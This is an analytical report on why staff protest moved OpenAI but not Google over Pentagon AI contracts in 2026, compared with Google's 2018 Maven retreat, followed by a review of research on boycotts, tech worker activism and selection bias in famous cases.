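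Researchers told Curi that they had helped push OpenAI towards accepting regulation. A source close to the Trump administration, who opposed the change, also held researchers responsible, complaining that they had "neutered" the company. An OpenAI spokesperson instead attributed the change to the company's own technology, saying that its policy positions depended on how quickly AI was advancing. Curi also reported that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to influence the rules. Any of these could have changed OpenAI's position, and no leaked messages about the bills show which mattered most.

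The company kept fighting limits on its industry. In September, Yildirim noted, it was among the backers of a new group that planned to work with local politicians to prevent bans on building data centres.

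## Why did protest fail to move Google in 2026?

Google's staff got much less from their employer in 2026 than OpenAI's did. On 27 April Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, a few hours after hundreds of employees had publicly asked it to refuse. In mid-November some of them were still trying to get Google out of the contract. In 2018 Google had given up Project Maven, also for the Pentagon, after a similar objection. The most likely explanation is that Google had more to lose by giving in than it did in 2018, and that its staff's protest did it much less harm.

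### What did Google change after Maven?

During the Maven dispute, staff spread the news on Google's internal social network and questioned executives about it every week. In August 2019, Google began to restrict such arguments with guidelines telling employees not to have "disruptive" conversations. Bloomberg's *Google Doesn’t Want Staff Debating Politics at Work Anymore* (2019) reported that Google was also building a tool for flagging problematic posts and setting up a team of moderators. Morris (2019) reported in *Google Cracks Down on Internal Political Debates* that the company objected to "a raging debate over politics or the latest news story" during the workday. The rules were not specifically about protests, but it is hard to argue about selling AI to the Pentagon without discussing politics.

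Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that Google had learned from the dispute. She said it closed many internal mailing lists and its social network, which made organising harder.

Google also fired activists. In November 2019 it dismissed four employees for what it called data security breaches, which critics called retaliation (De Vynck, Bergen and Gallagher, 2019, *Google Fires 4 Employees for Violating Data Security*). All four had taken some part in protests over Google's projects, including the drone work and the Chinese search engine (SiliconANGLE, 2019, *Fired workers accuse Google of unfair labor practices*). A year later the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces labour law, issued a complaint accusing Google of illegally spying on workers who were organising and then firing two of them (Abril, 2020, *Google illegally fired two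 activist employees, federal labor board alleges*). Employees didn't need a ruling on the complaint to conclude that organising was risky.

The next round of dismissals was larger. In 2024 employees protested against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract that provides Israel, including its military, with cloud computing and AI. Google fired more than two dozen of them, according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, and kept the contract.

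In February 2025, Google removed from its AI Principles the list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI lab Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement and later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". But the change made military work easier to defend. Microsoft had found it hard to justify its work for Unit 8200 because its own terms of service prohibited mass surveillance. Google could now sign a military contract without breaking any published rule of that kind.

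The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* presents all this as management spending three years making sure it could say yes, which suggests a plan. The evidence fits equally well with Google wanting more defence work and removing obstacles as it came across them.

### Two months of private lobbying

*Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), by DeepMind research scientist Alex Turner, is the best account of what happened inside Google in early 2026. He writes that he first tried, in January, to stop Google from selling cloud services to US immigration authorities. He then describes turning in February, when the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to accept "any lawful use" terms, to keeping Google from accepting them.

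Turner thought petitions, sit-ins and even a hundred ordinary engineers quitting would not move Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. AI projects depend on a few people who are very hard to replace, so Turner reasoned that ten of them might be enough, or even one. He preferred one, because a group could fall apart if Pichai offered some members large retention bonuses and the others no longer knew who was still committed.

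Turner chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a joint leader of the Gemini project, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. In a day or two, Turner and a few friends collected about 250 signatures at DeepMind and Google Research on a petition asking Dean to "do everything in your power" to stop a deal that allowed mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In March, Dean and other Google employees signed the court brief supporting Anthropic.

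This brief affected government officials rather than Google's executives. The New York Times, as quoted by Turner, reported that some Pentagon officials were already reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven. The signatures added to their worries, and some in the administration feared that Google might agree to a deal and then "bow out again". Turner believes these concerns delayed the negotiations.

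On 17 March Turner had lunch with Dean and brought a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. Under it, Dean would appoint a seven-member body to review government contracts. Google's cloud division would get two of the seats, and the body could delay a deal by at most ten days. If executives overrode its advice, all of Google's AI staff would be told in a yearly report. Dean did not take up the suggestion that he lead it.

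Turner then sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him on to more junior colleagues, who liked the proposal but said he wouldn't hear back for months. He pointed out that the Pentagon had given AI contractors until 8 July to accept its terms, and got no answer. Throughout March, managers had assured him that Google's leaders would not sign such a deal.

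Turner was a disappointed campaigner, and he won't give details of what Dean told him, but other reports support the outline of his account. The Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract* quotes the petition to Dean. A DeepMind researcher also told Transformer about the same assurances from management, though the researcher's account may not be independent of Turner's.

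Turner's claim that Dean could have stopped the deal is less secure. Turner infers from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to leave. This assumes that a threat would have worked, which is the point in dispute. Dean may have objected strongly in private and lost.

### The letter and the contract

On Monday 27 April, more than 600 employees signed an open letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. More than 20 of them were directors, senior directors or vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The signers argued that Google could not monitor what the military did with its AI on networks cut off from the outside world.

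Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. on the day the letter became public, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The letter had been out for only a few hours, so it had almost no chance of changing the decision. But executives could not have been surprised by it, because hundreds of researchers had been objecting since February.

The deal amended an existing contract worth up to $200 million. It allows the Pentagon to use Google's models for "any lawful governmental purpose". Under its terms, the models "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the US or autonomous weapons that lack proper human supervision, but Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions. Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who had called OpenAI's amendment a significant improvement, pointed out that "should not" places no enforceable obligation on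 the Pentagon.

Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI said it kept "full discretion" over its own, as Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported. Bullock read Google's agreement as requiring it to remove any technical safeguard that interfered with a lawful use. He told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee more, but that OpenAI had published only a small part of it and the unpublished parts might undermine that guarantee.

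Google did not tell its staff that it had signed a deal. A note in Monday's internal newsletter expressed support for the "consensus" on lawful use of AI without mentioning the deal, and employees shared news stories in group chats. On Tuesday, Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, wrote in a memo that "we have proudly worked with defence departments since Google's earliest days" and that the company would continue to do so.

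Walker gave several reasons. He said that Google had done classified work before, on cybersecurity, veterans' healthcare and translation for diplomats, that its approach was in line with that of other major AI labs, and that governments could already run open-source AI on their own systems. The last reason is weak, because the Pentagon would probably not have pressed the leading companies so hard if freely available models had met its needs. Walker agreed with the critics that AI was "not appropriate for domestic mass surveillance", or for autonomous weapons without proper oversight, and Google's spokespeople repeated this to reporters. The dispute was about whether to make the Pentagon promise not to use AI for these purposes.

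An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May. The Financial Times reported that the opponents were by then regrouping around demands for more transparency and better oversight. These were much smaller than a demand to refuse classified work altogether.

### Resignations and a union

A few people quit. René Mayrhofer, the director of Android platform security, had signed the Maven letter in 2018. He announced his departure in June, complaining in *Why I'm Forced to Say Farewell* (Mayrhofer, 2026) that "none of this is being debated or communicated within the company". Turner left on 9 June, according to his shorter account in Transformer, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. In July, Mayrhofer was the only other person he knew of who had left over the deal.

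Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, stopped working the day after the news of the contract, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October over Google's contracts with the US and Israel, as Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*.

Dean also left Google, in August. Turner praised him for honouring his pledge but admitted that nothing public linked his departure to the Pentagon. Dean may have had other reasons to leave: Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive the same day, and *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) connects the upheaval to DeepMind's wider troubles. The evidence so far is too weak to count Dean among the protesters.

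In May, some of DeepMind's British staff asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, a step nobody had tried over Maven. They wanted Google to restore its pledge on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. The CWU said 98 percent had voted in favour, but only its own members at DeepMind took part, so the figure is weak evidence of what the rest of the staff thought (Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). The campaign also planned "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on core products such as Gemini. A large strike of that kind would hurt Google much more than a petition, but none has been reported.

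Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks went badly, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body that settles disputes over union recognition. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, which Google would have to respect. About 1,000 employees would qualify for representation. John Chadfield of the CWU complained that managers had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google DeepMind said it had "acted in good faith from the outset" and had listened to staff on both sides (Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), summarising a WIRED report).

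Even if the unions win recognition, they might not get a say over military work. Google described their request as one to bargain over pay, hours and holiday. But recognition would make it easier to organise a strike and harder to dismiss the organisers, which could matter more than the formal bargaining topics.

### Did the staff have less power?

The two protests differed in several ways at once:

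| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified contract, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures when Google decided | More than 4,000 | About 600 |
| Resignations in protest | About a dozen, before the decision | At least three, all after it |
| Google's decision | Not to renew an existing contract | To sign new terms |
| Value to Google | $15 million over 18 months | Part of a contract worth up to $200 million |
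| Result | Google left and published principles | Google stayed and conceded nothing |

OpenAI added surveillance clauses to its Pentagon contract eight weeks before Google signed its own. Anything that weakened protest across the industry should have made OpenAI less likely to concede too, so it can't by itself explain why Google conceded nothing. It could still explain why neither company gave up its contract.

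The weak job market probably discouraged many employees from speaking up, but it was probably not the main reason protest failed. Current and former employees often blame it. They told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting have weakened their bargaining power, and that companies hope AI will replace some engineers. But some researchers should have had more bargaining power, because every AI company wanted to hire them. In 2024, Google agreed to a deal worth a reported $2.7 billion that brought back one such researcher, Noam Shazeer, who left again in June 2026 (Fortune (2026)). DeepMind researchers were prominent among the critics of the Pentagon deal, and Google ignored them too.

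The employees who protested hardly used their bargaining power. No leading researcher is publicly known to have threatened to quit before Google signed. The episode shows that complaints from valuable employees weren't enough without such a threat, but not that the threat would have failed.

Protest was also harder to organise. The researcher who spoke to Nolan said that many staff didn't know about the deal and some hadn't heard of the letter. Most employees who spoke to reporters did so anonymously, which is understandable after the dismissals of 2019 and 2024. Google's restrictions didn't make organising impossible, though. Turner posted a call to support Anthropic in a DeepMind discussion channel, noted which colleagues reacted with a heart, wrote to them privately about his petition, and quickly found 250 signers.

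Secrecy about the negotiations probably hurt the protest more than the closed mailing lists did. In 2018, staff had three months to build a campaign before Google decided whether to renew Maven. In 2026, they knew that Google was negotiating but not when it would sign, and their largest letter came out the day Google signed.

The number of signatures is the most obvious difference. About 5 percent of full-time staff signed the Maven petition. Google's workforce had passed 100,000 by 2019, according to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, so even 1,000 signatures in 2026 would be under 1 percent. A small protest is easier to dismiss as the view of a few activists.

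But the number of signatures explains only part of the outcome. Google kept Maven for weeks after more than 3,100 people had signed, and OpenAI amended its contract when only about 1 percent of its staff had signed a letter. Fear and poor communication may also partly explain the low number, in which case it is not a separate cause. If 4,000 people had signed by 27 April, Google would probably still have taken the contract, though it might have tried harder to get wording like OpenAI's.

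### Did Google have more to lose by giving in?

Walker's memo pointed to rivals that had already accepted similar terms, and a spokesperson described Google as part of "a broad consortium". If OpenAI and xAI were already supplying the Pentagon, a refusal by Google would not have kept AI off the Pentagon's classified networks, and "any lawful use" would have been harder to present as an extreme demand.

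This explanation doesn't fit what happened in 2018, when Microsoft and Amazon reportedly had similar contracts and Google left anyway. It also doesn't explain why Google accepted weaker terms than the Pentagon had agreed with OpenAI in March. If Google only wanted to match the rest of the industry, it could have asked for the same wording. Perhaps it did, but by late April the Pentagon had both OpenAI and xAI, so it needed Google less than it had needed OpenAI just after dropping Anthropic.

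Fear of the government is a more convincing explanation, because nothing like it existed in 2018. Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk threatened its business with other military contractors. Turner warned managers that Google was also vulnerable because it had many government contracts and antitrust cases. No executive has publicly given fear as a reason, but they would be unlikely to admit it.

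Two facts suggest that fear wasn't the whole explanation. Google wanted military work before anyone threatened it, and had removed its pledge on weapons a year earlier. Companies could also resist a little without being cut off. OpenAI reopened its contract within days of Anthropic's punishment. Microsoft filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which Google declined to do, and still reached an agreement with the Pentagon. Fear may explain why Google didn't refuse the contract, but it doesn't explain well why the limits were so weak.

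The work was also more valuable to Google than Maven had been. In March, Google began supplying AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, for unclassified work across the Pentagon's workforce of three million. The Pentagon's Emil Michael said classified networks would come later and that he was already discussing them with Google (Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026)). Refusing classified work might have put this larger business at risk.

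In 2018, however, Google's sales team also expected Maven to lead to far bigger contracts, including JEDI. The difference was that Google had been unlikely to win JEDI, whereas by 2026 it was already one of the Pentagon's main AI suppliers. OpenAI valued its Pentagon work too, and it kept its contract but changed the wording. Strategic value therefore explains Google's refusal to give up its contract much better than its refusal to amend it.

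Google's retreat in 2018 probably made it riskier to retreat again. Pentagon officials were openly worried that the company would give in to its staff a second time. Any visible concession, even a modest one like OpenAI's, would have confirmed that worry, and Google might have lost work unrelated to weapons. This is an inference from what officials told The New York Times, and no Google executive is on record as having reasoned this way. But it applies to Google and not to OpenAI, so it could explain why the two companies behaved differently.

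### Did anyone outside the company care?

Google attracted less attention than OpenAI. In March, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public, Google was "quietly expanding its Pentagon work" and gaining users faster than either, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic feud could help Google* (2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, told Nolan it was disappointing that Google's weaker contract had caused less public debate. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to her suspected Google was hoping people had moved on.

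The Information revealed the deal within a day, and Bloomberg, AFP, the Financial Times and Fortune all reported on it or on the protest. Google still didn't make even a small concession, which suggests that press coverage alone is not enough.

The protest at Google lacked the customer pressure that OpenAI had faced. Customers began deleting ChatGPT within a day of OpenAI's deal, but by the time Google signed, "any lawful use" was no longer new, and no comparable rush to leave Gemini became public. This explanation fits the evidence from OpenAI, where customers seem to have mattered more than the staff letter. A large boycott of Google that failed would have shown the explanation to be wrong, but none took place.

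Google probably would not walk away because of pressures common to the industry, especially the threat from the government and the value of the work. Its failure to make even the small concession OpenAI made had more to do with the lack of a customer revolt and the Pentagon's memory of Maven. Employees' weak organisation made both decisions easier for executives, but better organisation alone would probably not have changed the result.

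### The drone contest that Google did leave

Only weeks earlier, on 11 February, Google had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, although its proposal had been among the successful ones. Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing", but internal records showed that the decision followed an ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*. A spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on work where its models were most effective.

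Staff protest does little to explain the withdrawal, because it is unclear how many people at Google knew about the entry, and some of those working on it were disappointed to stop. The withdrawal came before the government punished Anthropic, so it doesn't show that Google would have taken the same risk in April. But it is some evidence that Google still wouldn't accept every kind of military work. Later stages of the contest were to cover everything from "launch to termination", and Google's reviewers could apparently still stop a project when they could see what it was for, as the privacy team had done with Dragonfly's data.

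Turner argues that the April contract avoids this kind of check. Reviewers can object to a proposal for drone swarms because its purpose is in the title. Under "any lawful use" terms, the Pentagon does not have to propose each new use to Google, so reviewers may never see a specific project to reject, and employees may never learn of one to protest.

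## What does research on protest say, and how far can these cases be trusted?

Maven, Dragonfly and OpenAI's exit agreements became famous because the companies changed course, so these cases alone could make protest and press exposure seem more effective than they are. Google's refusal in 2026 could be more typical. There seems to be no published success rate for protests at AI companies, but researchers have counted concessions to consumer boycotts, catalogued protests by technology staff and surveyed AI professionals about military work.

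### How often do companies give in to boycotts?

Brayden King, a management professor at Northwestern University, studied boycotts of US corporations that national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. About a quarter of the boycotts won concessions, according to *Consumer Boycotts* (2020), a summary of King's research by the media analysis company Commetric.

King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, argued that boycotts threaten both a company's tangible resources, such as sales, and its intangible ones, such as reputation, mainly through the media. Consistent with this, companies were more likely to concede when a boycott drew more media attention, and attention had a larger effect on companies whose reputations had already fallen. King told Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research that boycotts rarely hurt revenue, and that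 media attention predicts success better than the number of people who sign a petition or stop buying.

Press coverage can still cost shareholders money. King's related work covered 133 boycotts of 177 companies. The Kellogg School of Management, where King teaches, reports that a target's share price fell by an average of 0.5 percent after a boycott was announced, and by 0.7 percent for each day of national coverage if the boycott continued. For a company worth $1 trillion, 0.5 percent is $5 billion, more than 300 times what Google was due to earn from Maven. Share prices can recover, but these drops help to explain why executives worry about headlines even when few customers leave.

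King found that boycotts of companies with strong reputations also got more coverage, about 4.4 times as much as boycotts of companies with no particular reputation, according to Reason's *People Are Calling for Fans to Boycott the L.A. Clippers*. The easiest target may therefore be a company that people used to admire and have begun to doubt, which describes OpenAI in May 2024 quite well.

It is harder to say how much the coverage itself causes, because newspapers may write more about a boycott when the company already looks likely to yield. The boycotts King studied also predate the AI disputes, and most depended on shoppers. The Pentagon does not choose a supplier the way a shopper does, and OpenAI had no listed shares to fall in value when it gave up its exit agreements. The research fits OpenAI's amended Pentagon contract, which drew heavy coverage although only a small share of users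 joined the boycott. It fits Google's 2026 contract less well, because several large news organisations covered the protest and Google conceded nothing. But one refusal doesn't refute a finding about likelihoods, and even in King's sample about three-quarters of the boycotts won nothing.

### What do the records of staff protests show?

Research on protest by technology staff has mostly described it rather than measured how often it works. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) reviewed campaigns by AI researchers and engineers from 2013 to 2019. He credited their successes to a shared culture and to strong bargaining power, since companies wanted more AI specialists than they could find. Belfield quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as saying in 2019 that "researchers individually have a lot of power".

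Some of the successes Belfield cites are less well known than Maven. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared its new centre with an arms company would develop autonomous weapons. KAIST soon said it would not work on them.

Belfield judged that four of five conditions affecting workers' bargaining power favoured the AI community. AI companies' products needed constant upkeep and often depended on public goodwill, their staff were hard to replace, demand for specialists exceeded supply, and specialists were fairly willing to act together. The fifth condition, the structure of bargaining, favoured employers, because few staff had unions and non-disclosure agreements kept people quiet even after they left. OpenAI's exit agreements later turned out to be an extreme example of such agreements.

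Belfield also expected some of the advantages to weaken, because universities were training more specialists, a larger community might be less united, and the Pentagon and Silicon Valley might come to terms. The two largely did so in 2026, even though companies were still competing fiercely for the best researchers.

The paper's weakness is that it relies on a handful of prominent cases. In *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*, Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022) complained that it lacked a "convincing theory of why some campaigns succeed and others fail". They used a larger source, the Collective Action in Tech archive, to sort 150 actions over ethical issues by type, and counted 73 letters and petitions but only 11 protest strikes. They did not calculate a success rate either, and they described in detail only campaigns they considered successful.

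Two of the archive's founders, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, used it to study AI in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2024). They found 25 actions involving AI among more than 300 in the technology industry between 2010 and 2020. Ten of the 25 were protests against specific corporate contracts. Their list includes failures that few people remember. In one, an open letter asked Microsoft not to bid for JEDI, the Pentagon's cloud contract, but Microsoft bid and won.

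Even with a complete list of cases, researchers would have to decide what counts as success. In June 2020 about 250 Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel its contract with the Seattle police. Microsoft ignored this request but, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan write, banned the use of its facial recognition software the following month. The ban was a related concession, but it came during national protests that also moved IBM and Amazon to act. A researcher could reasonably record this case as either a failure or a partial success.

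The archive is also a poor guide to today's leading AI companies. Seven of the 25 AI actions targeted Google, none targeted OpenAI, and Anthropic did not exist yet. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan searched only English-language news, and 58 percent of the archive's actions through 2020 took place at seven American companies. Collective Action in Tech describes itself as an organising project that aims to build "counter-power" against the industry, so its contributors may know more about campaigns they support. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Collective Action in Tech Archive* (2022), a directory entry updated in July 2026, says the project "has been put to rest", with 506 actions on record.

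A newer count shows that such records can miss many protests. In *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, Abdalla (2025) searched US newspapers for actions by staff at Google and Microsoft and, from 11,859 articles, identified 153 actions up to March 2025. Anonymous leaks and quiet internal protests, such as petitions, each made up 22 percent. Only about 40 percent of the actions overlapped with the archive. Part of the gap exists because Abdalla, unlike the archive, included people who acted alone, but each list must also have missed protests that the other recorded.

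Abdalla found that reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then declined. Staff may have protested less after companies began punishing them, or newspapers may have lost interest, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Abdalla also writes that successes have become rarer. That is plausible after the dismissals at Google and Microsoft, but the study counted actions without measuring their results.

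Protest can also have effects that a list of concessions would leave out. Using regression analysis, Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025) found in *Unlikely Organizers* that protests over social issues at a technology company made labour activism over working conditions there more likely six months to a year later. They suggest that campaigning together creates solidarity among staff and conflict with management. MIT Technology Review's *Why the balance of power in tech is shifting toward workers* (2022) reported a similar change, with 12 new tech unions in 2021 after years of open letters. DeepMind's British staff also turned to labour organising, seeking union recognition after their petitions failed. However, Tan and colleagues measured whether people organised, and a union that forms after a failed petition may also fail.

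For *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), Sum, Konvicka and colleagues interviewed 44 organisers in the United States about their motives, strategies and obstacles. Such interviews can explain why people organise, but organisers are not well placed to judge how often protest works.

### Do most AI professionals object to military work?

AI professionals surveyed in 2020 were divided over working on Pentagon-funded projects, although the Maven petition had given many people the impression that AI engineers were united against the Pentagon. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, emailed the survey to about 4,000 AI professionals at US companies that spring. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reported that 38 percent of those who answered felt positive about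 working on an AI project with Pentagon funding, nearly 40 percent were neutral and less than a quarter were negative. A later CSET article reported that 7 percent were extremely negative.

The purpose of a project made a large difference to whether people were willing to work on it. The researchers randomly gave people different descriptions of a contract that their employer might bid for. Of the 21 people who read about predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 18 (86 percent) were willing to work on the project, compared with 8 of the 19 (42 percent) who read about giving American soldiers augmented-reality headsets for combat. The groups were so small that the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between humanitarian and battlefield projects was statistically significant.

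People who disliked a project mostly said they would avoid working on it, and very few said they would resign, protest in public or speak out openly. A company could therefore have many employees who object to a contract and hear from only a few of them. The survey also helps explain why objectors can be slow to organise. Only 17 percent of respondents said they always knew who was funding their projects, and more than three-quarters trusted their own employer to develop AI in the public interest.

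Only 160 people replied, a response rate of 4 percent, and those who ignored the email may have had different views. Aiken and colleagues removed references to national security from some invitations, but this made no clear difference to the response rate. That is some evidence that the topic didn't deter people from replying, though the researchers call the results preliminary.

A larger survey by the research organisation RAND in 2021 had similar results. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, which compares the two surveys, reports that most of RAND's 1,178 respondents were comfortable with a wide range of military uses of AI, but 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. RAND's response rate was even lower, at 1.1 percent.

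Both surveys are several years old, and neither covered "any lawful use" contracts, which do not name a purpose for staff to judge. They also measured what people thought or said they would do, which can differ from what they do when their job is at stake. Still, the surveys make it unlikely that the Maven petitioners spoke for nearly everyone in the field, and they suggest that signatures are a poor measure of opinion. If Google's staff in 2026 had views like those in the CSET survey, many thousands would have disliked the idea of battlefield work, but only about 600 signed the letter before Google agreed to the contract.

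### How can famous cases mislead?

Selection bias arises when the cases people see differ systematically from those they don't. Suppose staff at various companies start 100 protests and 10 succeed. The press covers 8 of the 10 successes, because a company cancelling a contract is news, but only 9 of the 90 failures, because a petition that management ignores usually isn't.

| | Press covers it | Press does not cover it | Total |
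|---|---|---|---|
| Protest succeeds | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Protest fails | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

A newspaper reader would see 17 protests, 8 of them successful, and conclude that protest works 47 percent of the time, when the true rate is 10 percent. The reader would be badly wrong even if every article were accurate, and reading more articles of the same kind would not help.

Anyone who knew how much more likely the press was to cover a success than a failure could correct for the difference. In the example, the press covers 80 percent of successes and 10 percent of failures, so a success is eight times as likely to be covered as a failure. Among the cases covered, the odds of success are 8 to 9. Dividing those odds by eight gives 1 to 9, a true success rate of 10 percent.

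The same correction could apply to King's boycotts, since all of them had reached national newspapers. A success rate of 25 percent means odds of 1 to 3. If newspapers were twice as likely to report a boycott that went on to succeed as one that failed, the odds for all boycotts would be 1 to 6, a success rate of about 14 percent. Nobody knows the real ratio, and it could be close to one, because newspapers often report a boycott when it starts, before its outcome is known. Some failures also get a lot of coverage, especially when a company fires the protesters or calls the police.

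### What about concessions that nobody sees?

Press coverage probably makes protest look more successful than it is, but secrecy can make it look less successful. A company may give in quietly, or deny that pressure influenced its decision. If nobody had leaked Greg Brockman's message to OpenAI's staff about his donations, outsiders would have counted the employees' complaints as a failure. When Google officially explained why it left the drone-swarm contest, it did not mention its ethics review. In the illustrative example, if 5 of the 81 unreported failures were really quiet concessions, the true success rate would be 15 percent instead of 10.

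Companies may also drop a plan before anyone protests, because they expect trouble. For example, executives might discuss selling a surveillance tool, remember the Maven protest, and abandon the idea in the same meeting. This *anticipatory restraint* could be the most important effect of a famous protest, but it would not appear in any archive because there would be no plan for employees to petition against or reporters to expose.

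According to Belfield, in 2020 the US government and some company managers wanted the leading AI organisations to work on military AI, including autonomous weapons. They needed employees to agree, and a significant group would not. Managers who expected a refusal might not have proposed such projects. But they could also have held back because the technology was not ready or the work did not pay, so we can't tell from the lack of weapons projects alone whether employees were the reason.

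Even a well-known success can be uncertain for this reason. In December 2016, after Donald Trump had said he would track Muslims in the United States, technology workers began signing a pledge not to build databases that would target people by religion. The pledge gathered 2,843 signatures, and companies including Google, Microsoft and IBM made similar commitments. The Trump administration did not pursue the policy. Boag and colleagues count this as a success, and the pledge may have helped, since it gave officials reason to expect trouble finding a contractor. But the administration might have dropped the policy anyway for legal or political reasons.

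The expectation of protest can make companies more cautious, but it made Google's executives more secretive about Dragonfly. Abdalla reports that companies have also signed contracts with clauses that stop them from cancelling because of pressure from workers. So the memory of Maven may have led some companies to avoid controversial work and others to make such work harder to stop.

Companies may drop some plans before they become public because they expect opposition, but a convincing example needs evidence that executives seriously considered a plan and dropped it for that reason. Minutes or internal emails could provide that evidence. Without them, the claim that a company would have done something worse is almost impossible to test, so it would be a mistake to assume that many unseen successes make up for the visible failures.

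### Can a single case still prove anything?

Selection bias makes it hard to estimate how often protest works, but it does not stop researchers from establishing why a particular company changed course. Failed petitions elsewhere would not change what Diane Greene told Google's cloud staff on 1 June 2018, or the fact that OpenAI released its former employees six days after Vox's first article. Process tracing relies on this kind of detail, so the evidence that protest ended Google's work on Maven would be just as strong if no other protest had ever succeeded.

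But the documents have their own selection problem. Employees who oppose a project are more likely to leak papers about it, so the best-documented cases tend to have sources who believe the opposition mattered. This is a greater concern for Dragonfly than for OpenAI's exit agreements, because OpenAI's own papers are public.

Cases where pressure failed help show which conditions matter, particularly when the company and the demand stay the same. Amazon, for example, refused a demand over facial recognition in 2018 but adopted a moratorium in 2020. This is only one comparison, however, and Amazon's circumstances changed in several ways in between.

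Employees cannot use these cases to estimate how likely their next petition is to succeed. To make a reliable estimate, researchers would have to list protests before they knew the results, such as every petition that staff started at several AI companies over a few years. They would have to follow each one long enough to catch late or quiet concessions. They would also need access to internal message boards, which companies have little reason to give them.
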